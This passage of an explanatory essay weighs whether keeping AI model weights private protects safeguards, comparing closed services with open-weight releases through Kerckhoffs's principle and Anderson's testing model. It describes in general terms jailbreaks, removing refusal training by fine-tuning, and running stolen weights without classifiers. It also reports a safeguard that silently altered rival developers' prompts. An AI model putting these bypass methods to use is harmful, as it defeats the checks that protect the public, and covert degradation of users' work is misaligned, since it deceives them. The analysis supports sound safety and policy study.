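# Whether withholding model weights protects AI safeguards

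## Model weights, safeguards and what an attacker can see

Once training ends, an AI language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Leading models have billions of them. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, study and change the model.

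Some developers keep that file on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, while others put it online for anyone to download. The choice matters for misuse because developers also build safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers and security researchers disagree about how much keeping the weights private protects those safeguards. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two separate benefits of private weights as one.

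### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control a customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. Some open-weight models, including Kimi, are also open source, which means their source code is public, but others are not.

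A company can offer both closed and open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) associates Anthropic and OpenAI with closed frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face with open weights, but OpenAI also offers open-weight models.

A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already copied. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share.

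"Closed" means only that a developer withholds a model's weights. Such a developer can still publish a detailed account of how its safeguards work, as Anthropic has done for some of its own, and a developer that releases its weights can withhold its training data.

### One harmful request in a closed service

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the layers of safeguards that apply when a person with an account on a closed service asks for help making a chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity.

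A company that hosts its own model has some information about who is using it and can adjust the safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's model refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity help to accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk. Anthropic lets some customers with a legitimate business need use a model without the real-time classifiers described below, after staff have examined the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security.

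The service usually adds a system prompt to the request, giving the model standing instructions on how to respond. An input classifier also checks the request. Safety classifiers like this one are separate systems that score requests or answers and block the ones they rate as harmful. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them. Its researchers write a "constitution" that sets out forbidden and permitted content, generate synthetic examples from it, and train the classifier on those examples. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

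Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes these classifiers as blocking a limited class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company's test results fit that description. The classifiers it was preparing for release blocked either the prompt or the reply for 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected full coverage of WMDP, which deliberately leaves out the questions closest to the threats that worry the company. The classifiers blocked all the material related to planning an attack from an internal biology trial.

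If the request gets through, it reaches a model that the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, using feedback from human or AI raters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls this refusal training the first line of defence but says it is too weak to prevent all misuse, which is why separate classifiers have become standard for frontier models. OpenAI's figures suggest how much the strength of refusal training can vary between models. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%.

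Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a copy of the weights includes the tendency to refuse. The copy does not include classifiers, which are separate programs on the developer's servers.

If the model does begin to answer, an output classifier checks the reply as it is produced and can cut it off partway. In Anthropic's original design, this classifier checked only the reply, so it could miss a dangerous answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses this gap with an "exchange" classifier, which assesses the reply together with the request. Some developers also monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT‑5.6. Such checks can take less computation than running a second language model over the text, but they require access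 to the model's internals while it runs.

Depending on which layer worked, the user sees either a refusal written by the model or an empty or blocked response from the surrounding system. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, counts the two separately. In its tests of closed models, most of these cases were blocks, notably from Gemini, and they occurred in well under 1% of samples. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that AI providers document, notes that Anthropic's programming interface labels a refusal with a specific stop reason. Anthropic does not publish a full list of its refusal categories.

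The developer can still act after the conversation ends. Anthropic runs further classifiers offline, which can outperform the real-time ones because no user is waiting for a reply. For high-risk users, OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring covers to catch abuse that no single message reveals. Traffic-level monitoring means looking for misuse across many requests and accounts instead of one request at a time. It can lead to account bans. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

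### Jailbreaks and levels of access

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work only on certain questions. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop this kind.

Anthropic reasons that a would-be weapon maker without expertise would probably have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, so one lucky answer would help little. It therefore concentrates on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on question after question within a field and leave the model's answers detailed and correct. It tested for them by red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers got eight questions about chemical weapons, and a strategy counted as universal only if it could get the model to answer all of them.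 Anthropic concedes that the protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough to do harm.

How hard a jailbreak is to find depends partly on what the attacker can observe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, a person can only send requests and see the replies. With white-box access, a person has the weights, so they can inspect every internal calculation. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further to add or remove behaviour. Grey-box access is black-box access plus varying amounts of inside information, such as classifier scores or design documents.

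Confidence scores help an attacker by showing whether an attempt came closer to succeeding than the last one, which gives the attacker a direction to search in. A bare "blocked" shows only that the attempt failed. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attackers who learn only a system's final decision from those who also see how confident the system was, but it classes both situations as black-box attacks. For safeguards, it seems more useful to count visible scores as grey-box access, since a developer can hide them and still offer the service.

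A closed service can also give its customers more than black-box access. Some companies sell fine-tuning, where the customer supplies examples and receives an altered version of the model that still runs on the company's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove a closed model's refusal training. Anthropic says fine-tuning could make safeguards harder to enforce, and it has committed to reassessing its safeguards before offering fine-tuning in a significantly new form.

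### Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

Cryptographers faced the question of what to keep secret long before AI developers did. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, given in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the system must not require secrecy, and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, the principle that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

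The third rule requires keys that users can easily change. Petitcolas concludes from the two rules together that any secret is a place where a security system can break, so designers should keep secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace. Designers don't have to publish the system, but it must not fail if it is published.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know it, and he gave two replies. First, he argued that ignorance of the design can be treated as part of the key. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message has three families of keys to consider, which adds little when a simple substitution cipher alone has 26! possible keys, a 27-digit number. Second, he called the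 assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Engineers object to it mainly when it is the only protection, and many accept concealment as an extra layer on a design that would be secure without it. Kerckhoffs's standard is the opposite: a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Researchers disagree about whether AI safeguards can meet this standard, and about which part of them would correspond to the key.

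### Hiding information and controlling use

Withholding the weights prevents outsiders from examining the model's internal calculations to work out where its safeguards fail. It also keeps the model running where the developer can check each request, change the safeguards, and stop service to one user or to everyone.

These benefits usually occur together, but a developer can lose one and keep another. The audit paper describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on a model through the developer's system without being able to copy the weights. The outsider could learn a great deal about the inside of the model, but the developer could still end the session. A thief who copies the weights may know nothing about the design of the developer's classifiers, but that secrecy no longer protects anything because the thief's computer does not run the classifiers.

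Kerckhoffs's principle applies to hidden information and much less to control. An attacker who had read every design document for a closed service would still have to send each request to the developer's servers, from an account the developer can close. The attacker would be better equipped than an ordinary user, perhaps much better, but the developer could still observe them.

It helps to distinguish between the secrets a developer may keep. The model weights are the most consequential, because anyone who obtains them gains both information about the model and control over it. They are also the hardest to replace, since a stolen model keeps working even if the developer trains a new one.

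An attacker who had the classifier's weights and scores could measure how close an attempt came to passing, but would still have to send the finished attack through the service. The classifier is also fairly quick to replace. Anthropic says creating an updated one takes 30 to 40 minutes, followed by an hour or two of evaluation and sometimes days of delay before it goes into production. A developer can change the system prompt and the blocking rules, which include the exact topics covered and the score at which a block takes effect, more easily than it can retrain a model or classifier. That makes them closer to the replaceable secrets that Kerckhoffs wanted.

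Developers publish some details of their safeguards and withhold others. Anthropic has described its classifier method in public papers, but *Beyond Training* found that specific classifier weights and thresholds remain proprietary. Anthropic also redacted the public version of its safeguards report, removing information that could help attackers, among other things.

The table shows what each side knows and can do in three situations. In the first, the attacker is assumed to have an ordinary account and no inside information.

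| | Closed service | Stolen weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The requests, the replies, any visible block, and whatever the developer has published about its safeguards | Everything inside the model; perhaps nothing about the classifiers, blocking rules or system prompt | Everything inside the model, and any documents or safety tools released with it |
| What the attacker can do | Try jailbreaks; open new accounts; fine-tune the model if the service sells this | Run the model in private without classifiers; fine-tune it freely; pass copies on | The same, with no theft to commit or conceal |
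| What the developer knows | The requests and replies, and the history of each account | Possibly that a theft took place; nothing about private use of the copy | That the weights are public; little about who runs them or for what |
| What the developer can do | Block a request, update the safeguards, ban an account, withdraw the model | Try to shut down copies that come to light; go on protecting its own service | Release a safer version, while old copies stay in use |

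A thief therefore ends up with much the same technical powers as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but fewer people get that far. Anthropic considers both a thief who keeps the model for private use and one who makes a version without safeguards widely available. It rates both as unlikely because its security controls would make theft very hard for the vast majority of attackers, and a widely available copy would also have to escape the company's notice. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, among the steps the company took to secure Astra and similar models internally.

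When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers don't need to steal them. The developer can still release classifiers alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such external tools as trivial for users to disable. Refusal training comes with every copy of the weights, but anyone who has a copy can also remove it with further training.

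## The case that withholding weights is a real barrier

In late July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated one. He added that open-weight models may still carry more risk than closed ones because "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

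### What Amodei claims and what he concedes

Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. His secondary worry is that people will use capable models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (roughly, that they will not behave as their developers intended). He compares open and closed models only when he discusses this secondary worry.

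The permanence of a release matters most where defence is slow. Amodei fears that in biology, capable models might let attackers quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, a developer that discovered the danger after publishing the weights would have no good way to respond.

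He concedes that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He thinks banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse, because misusers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He says open models "potentially" present a higher risk, and that testing should determine whether they do and whether developers can reduce it. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) had already proposed that frontier developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them.

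The offer to let tests decide may do little for open-weight models that depend on safeguards. When Anthropic set out its own red-teaming requirement in 2025, it noted in a footnote that the tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a model whose weights were released, because fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. If the mandatory tests resembled Anthropic's, an open-weight model could pass by lacking dangerous capabilities, but would struggle to pass because of its safeguards alone.

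### The argument from control

Justin Cappos, the New York University cybersecurity professor, holds a similar view and does not run an AI company. He told CBS News in October 2026 that companies running their own models can stop users from doing certain things, whereas the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Neither he nor Amodei sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to go like this:

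1. Some models could give dangerous help if nothing restrained them.
2. Classifiers and monitoring work only on requests that pass through the developer's system.
3. Anyone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere, so their requests never pass through that system.
4. Refusal training, which does stay with the weights, is too weak to prevent misuse alone.
5. Therefore, the developer's safeguards are worth no more than the security of the weights.

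The argument is weak for a model that would be fairly harmless without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that the company's weaker models add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them, and the company protects those models less heavily. But Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes the pre-release tests of this more recent model, says that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could make them much more capable of causing harm.

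Mythos 5 also shows how much can depend on software outside the weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, Mythos 5 has the same weights as another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and puts broader classifiers around Fable 5. The company found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing software exploits. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs at about the older model's level. The classifiers are separate from the weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5's cyber abilities.

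Refusal training would probably not make up for the missing classifiers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many effective universal jailbreaks were already public and got around refusals in most models without such classifiers. Someone with a copy of the weights might not need to retrain the model, since they could use a published jailbreak and the developer could not patch their copy. This part of the argument could weaken if researchers find safeguards that are hard to remove from the weights. Amodei himself mentions promising research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on "modular training strategies" for making open-weight models safer.

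Withheld weights are more secure against some attackers than others. An attacker who wants unrestricted help can either jailbreak the service or obtain the weights, and will presumably choose whichever is easier. Published weights are easily available to anyone with suitable hardware, while stolen weights are available only to the thief unless the thief shares them. If an intelligence service stole a model and kept it secret, an amateur with an ordinary account would still have to get past the public service's classifiers.

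### How Anthropic pairs safeguards with weight security

Anthropic built this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. The 2025 version required stronger protection for models with certain capabilities, such as the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic scientific education. A model with that ability had to meet two AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards. The Deployment Standard required safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the Security Standard required strong protection against most attackers who try to steal the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic applied both standards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

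The company expects that an amateur weapon maker would need sustained help, and its explanation for the pairing follows from this. The classifiers are supposed to make such help hard to get, but someone who stole the weights could get it without restriction.

Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls in 2025. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up terabytes, stealing them under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary. Another control requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access then expires automatically.

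Anthropic kept the two-part structure of ASL-3 when it rewrote its policy, though it said in February 2026 that it had found the earlier lists of required controls too rigid. Its February report lists weight security alongside classifiers and payments for reported jailbreaks as measures against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also recommends that other frontier developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

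Another reason to strengthen service safeguards and weight security together is that better safeguards could lead to more attempts to steal the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects thieves to have more reason to go after the weights as it closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly or making the model's outputs less useful for training a rival model.

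However, the Security Standard does not cover some of the most capable thieves: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, around ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic's stated reason for excluding them has changed. In the 2025 policy, it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded outside groups' ability to do harm. In February 2026, it said that defending against nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer had reached that level of security.

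The 2025 reason is also harder to apply to Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks the unguarded model could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", a group that overlaps with state hacking programmes. ASL-3 seems to make withholding the weights a barrier to criminals and amateurs, but a much less certain one against a determined state.

### What can fail while the weights stay private

The argument from control implies that safeguards running on the developer's servers require the weights to be withheld, but not that withholding them is enough. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered seven ways that someone might get sustained help with a weapon, and only two involved stolen weights. Withholding the weights does not block the other five, which are using a public jailbreak, finding a new one, buying one on the black market, abusing a trusted customer's exemption, and asking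 seemingly harmless questions whose answers together provide that help.

Anthropic thought a public jailbreak was the most likely of the seven. It expected a highly effective one to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. In February 2026 it reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. But people working with the company had found some privately, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped.

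Some requests can also reach a closed model without passing through a classifier. The February report describes a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and a few hundred other exempt users. It also covers Claude Gov, a product for people with US security clearances who work on classified networks. Anthropic does not require classifiers there and said it did not monitor use, so it relies heavily on the government's vetting and controls.

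Anthropic had chosen to make those exceptions, but it later found one it had not noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside contractors who rate its models' answers used the models without the biological classifiers that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, this involved roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped any record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept. Apart from red-teaming, the check flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the August report.

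The gap opened the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3 and was still open when the company published its February report. During that time, someone could get past the blocking classifiers without stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak.

A smaller incident in April 2026 better supports the closed approach. Contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, which let them reach several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if the contractors had copied the weights.

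The record on monitoring is mixed as well. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the company says it detected and shut down operations that included cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns and biological research. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would probably have seen none of this. But the report can only cover the misuse that Anthropic found, so it doesn't measure what share of all misuse the company caught.

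Running the service lets a developer monitor use, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In February Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on its offline search for jailbreaks because the results were not actionable enough. By August it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to support traffic-level monitoring for cyber campaigns and weapons work. Customers whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining any data would lose some privacy under this change.

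### The commercial interest of closed developers

Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it withholds, so it stands to gain if governments and customers see open-weight models as dangerous. Amodei acknowledged in his post that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, White House AI adviser David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

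The accusation gained support when Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI, its two biggest closed-model rivals, signed after initially holding back, so a commercial interest in closed models does not determine a company's position. Signatories can have commercial interests too; Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open-weight models. Amodei's opposition to a ban does not prove that he is disinterested, since he supports restrictions on chip sales to China that would hinder some of Anthropic's competitors.

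A commercial motive is a reason to check the argument, but its central claim is true regardless of motive. Someone with a copy of the model can run it without the developer's classifiers. Cappos, who has no model to sell, makes much the same point.

The interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily test, such as how hard the weights are to steal or how often the safeguards fail. The research organisation GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them in the public version without identifying which six. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but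 had not. He also credits Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's security measures. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI use inside the company. He or she found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise did not test how well Anthropic guards its weights. On weight security, Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had examined its early design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions", but it did not say what they were.

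## The case that closed weights give false assurance

Three days before Amodei's post, a large group of companies published the letter that Anthropic had declined to sign, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft coordinated the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry risks, but they object to the assumption that closed models are safer by default.

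### What the letter claims and concedes

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories expect open weights to lower prices, strengthen competition and free customers from relying on one supplier. Their security argument takes up two paragraphs. Closed models, they write, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and if everyone depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. When the weights are public, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories cite open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity.

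The signatories also concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is close to Amodei's point about permanence. The two sides disagree about whether openness produces enough defensive work to make up for these problems. The signatories think it does, while CBS News reported Amodei's reply that openness was at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

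Many of the letter's signatories gain from open models. They include chipmakers such as Nvidia; Hugging Face, which hosts the models; and Together AI, which sells computing services for them. But OpenAI, Google and Amazon also signed, and all three sell access to closed models. The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. A company can support that while keeping its own best model private, so these three signatures don't show that the companies consider withheld weights useless.

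### Failures that outsiders cannot see

*The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (2026), by the security engineer Niels Provos, gives an example of behaviour that customers could not have detected. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's system card described a safeguard that would make it less effective for people developing rival frontier models. The safeguard would do this without notifying them, for example by modifying their prompts. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash, the company switched within days to a visible safeguard, which passes these requests to an older model.

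Provos compares the original design to a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that quietly produces faulty results whenever it detects a competing compiler. A customer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the cause was a bad prompt, ordinary variation or a hidden policy. Provos admits he cannot show that the safeguard ever affected his work, but he still kept Fable 5 away from any code where silent damage would matter.

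His essay is mainly about the danger of depending on a supplier. The hidden safeguard was working as Anthropic intended, and people learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it. But if customers cannot tell when a safeguard is acting on their requests, they probably cannot tell when one has stopped working either. The contractor accounts that ran without biological classifiers for almost a year are a better example of the failure the signatories describe, since outsiders learned of the lapse only when Anthropic told them.

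Publishing the weights would not have exposed that failure, because the fault was in a setting on Anthropic's servers. An auditor with access to the company's logs and account settings might have found it. The signatories' point about undetected failures therefore supports outside inspection of closed services more than it supports open weights.

Open weights make it easier to test the model itself. Researchers can keep one version indefinitely, repeat each other's experiments and study the model's internal calculations. But nobody can read billions of weights the way an engineer reads source code, so Provos overstates the difference when contrasting closed weights "you cannot read" with open models that customers can audit. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that people often have to judge deep learning systems by their inputs and outputs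 alone.

Hall and colleagues discuss AI transparency in general rather than AI security, but their account of computer security explains how false assurance arises. Like many engineers, they accept concealment as an extra layer of protection. However, a company that relies on concealment may feel safer than it is and lose the outside scrutiny that would have corrected the mistake.

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security researcher Ross Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. They had been around for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to their fairly obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The long period without known attacks had been weak evidence of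 security, because hardly anyone had been looking for them.

Anthropic's classifiers have had extra scrutiny because the company has published its general method and pays people who report jailbreaks. A lack of reported failures would be much less reassuring for a closed developer that did neither.

### Kerckhoffs's principle applied to a closed model

Kerckhoffs's test is to ask what would still work if an attacker captured the system. For a closed AI service, that depends on what the attacker captures.

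A good classifier should still block dangerous requests even if an attacker gets the design documents and learns how the developer trains its classifiers and which topics they cover. A classifier that works only because attackers don't know what it detects would fail this test.

If the attacker also gets the classifier's weights and blocking thresholds, the service is weaker until the developer replaces the classifier, but it has not failed completely.

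If an attacker gets the main model's weights, none of the safeguards is reliable any longer, so the service fails Kerckhoffs's test. On this view, a closed developer's several layers of safeguards all depend on keeping one very large secret, the weights.

Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, but model weights are poorly suited to that role because they are long and hard to change. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, explains that keys work as secrets because they are short and easy to change, whereas most other secrets cannot be made secret again once they are exposed. This is a problem for anyone who might defend closed models by arguing that the weights are the key.

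Replacing a stolen model would also achieve less than replacing a stolen cipher key. Changing the key protects all of an army's later messages, though the spy can still read old ones. If a developer trains a new model after a theft, it protects only the abilities that the new model has and the stolen one lacks.

The comparison also breaks down because people can get past the safeguards without the weights. An enemy who knows everything about a well-designed cipher except the key should not be able to read the messages. But an AI company runs its model for anyone with an account, so a customer who finds a jailbreak can get a dangerous answer while the weights remain secure. A developer therefore cannot cite its weight security as evidence that its service is hard to misuse.

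This does not mean that Kerckhoffs's principle requires developers to publish weights. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher to remain secure after the enemy captured it, but he did not want armies to hand over the messages it protected. Weights are more like the message than the cipher or the key, because they contain the dangerous abilities that the safeguards are meant to control. An account credential is closer to a key. When contractors used a stolen credential to reach Anthropic's restricted models in April 2026, the company could cut off their access.

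The principle is most useful as a standard for the safeguards around a model. It supports designing classifiers that work even when attackers understand them, and it gives developers a reason to let outsiders check them. It has little bearing on whether to release the weights of the model that the classifiers protect.

### The comparison with open-source software

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* divides software security into four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and getting the patch to users. In an open project, the community can take part in each stage, while in a closed project only the vendor can see and fix the code.

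Public weights can help with finding and confirming a model's flaws, since more people can examine it. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. For open-weight models, the biggest difficulty is getting fixes to the copies that people are running.

Someone who runs a vulnerable web server usually wants the patch, because they would be the victim of an attack. But someone who wants an open-weight model to help with a weapon has no reason to install a safer version, because the flaw is useful to them and will still be in their old copy.

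The comparison with open-source software works better when the user is the one at risk. A hospital might discover that outsiders can trick its open-weight model into revealing patient records. It would want a fix, and it could test and install one without waiting for a single vendor. So the history of open-source software is good evidence that openness can protect a model's users, but much weaker evidence that it can protect other people from them.

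Hall and colleagues' own case study shows how openness can improve a field without repairing an earlier release. Companies and public bodies once published census data, Netflix viewing histories and other personal records after removing names and similar details. Researchers showed they could still identify people in the data. Their published attacks made organisations more careful and helped lead to differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a dataset reveals about any one person. But nobody could withdraw the records that were already public. Similarly, a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release if its safeguards turn out to be removable.

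Supporters of openness can also point to tools such as encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor. Criminals use both, but security researchers have overwhelmingly defended them because the same features protect dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues see only "limited parallels" with AI misuse. They also mention a suggestion that AI may be more like biosecurity than software security, because vulnerabilities in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix.

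### When openness helps attack and defence equally

In 2002 Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under certain conditions. His argument starts from a result about software testing. After long testing and bug removal, the chance that the next test produces a security failure is roughly

E ≈ K/t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the amount of testing halves the chance of failure.

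Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders did all their testing with the code and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' chance of success per test falls to K/(λt), which is the advantage closed developers hope for.

But if the defenders also tested without the code, their t hours of work achieved only as much as t/λ hours would have with it. They left more bugs behind, so an attacker who could see the code would succeed with probability λK/t. An attacker who can't see it is λ times less effective, so the probability returns to K/t. If λ is 5, a bug that takes ten minutes to find with the code takes fifty without it, but more of the easy bugs remain.

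Full access gives closed AI developers an advantage in testing their own models. Anderson thought this advantage would fade for ordinary commercial software, because a few dozen insiders test the product with the code, and then perhaps tens of thousands of outsiders test it without. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' testing would soon outweigh the insiders'. An AI developer would keep more of its advantage if its own staff did a large share of all the serious testing.

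Anderson later specified that his result holds only if the system has many independent bugs, testers find them at random, and developers fix each one immediately. A hosted service comes closer to meeting the last condition than downloaded weights do, because one update on the developer's servers reaches every user. If attackers and defenders find flaws equally quickly, the release method whose fixes reach more copies has the advantage.

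Anderson discusses an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that if bugs are numerous and independent, fixing one makes software only slightly harder to attack, but publishing it makes unpatched copies trivial to attack. If jailbreaks are also numerous and independent, publishing one for an open-weight model would do lasting harm, because people who want to misuse the model will keep unpatched copies.

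A company that can deliver fixes quickly may still choose not to. Anderson's team dealt with vendors that kept quiet about bugs and released patches only when forced, for instance by television coverage. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. Hall and colleagues see similar obstacles in AI, where many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Keeping weights closed leads to faster fixes only if the developer hears about problems and has a reason to act on them.

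Anderson also gives an extreme example in which neither openness nor secrecy helps much. A system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds roughly 1,000 bugs, with only about a 0.1% chance that they include the attacker's. If a model has anything like this many possible jailbreaks, its developer cannot rely on finding them all first and also needs ways to notice and stop misuse.

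### Which disclosures help defenders

The American law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to reconcile two familiar slogans. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. His answer was that disclosure has separate effects on attackers and defenders, which gives four cases:

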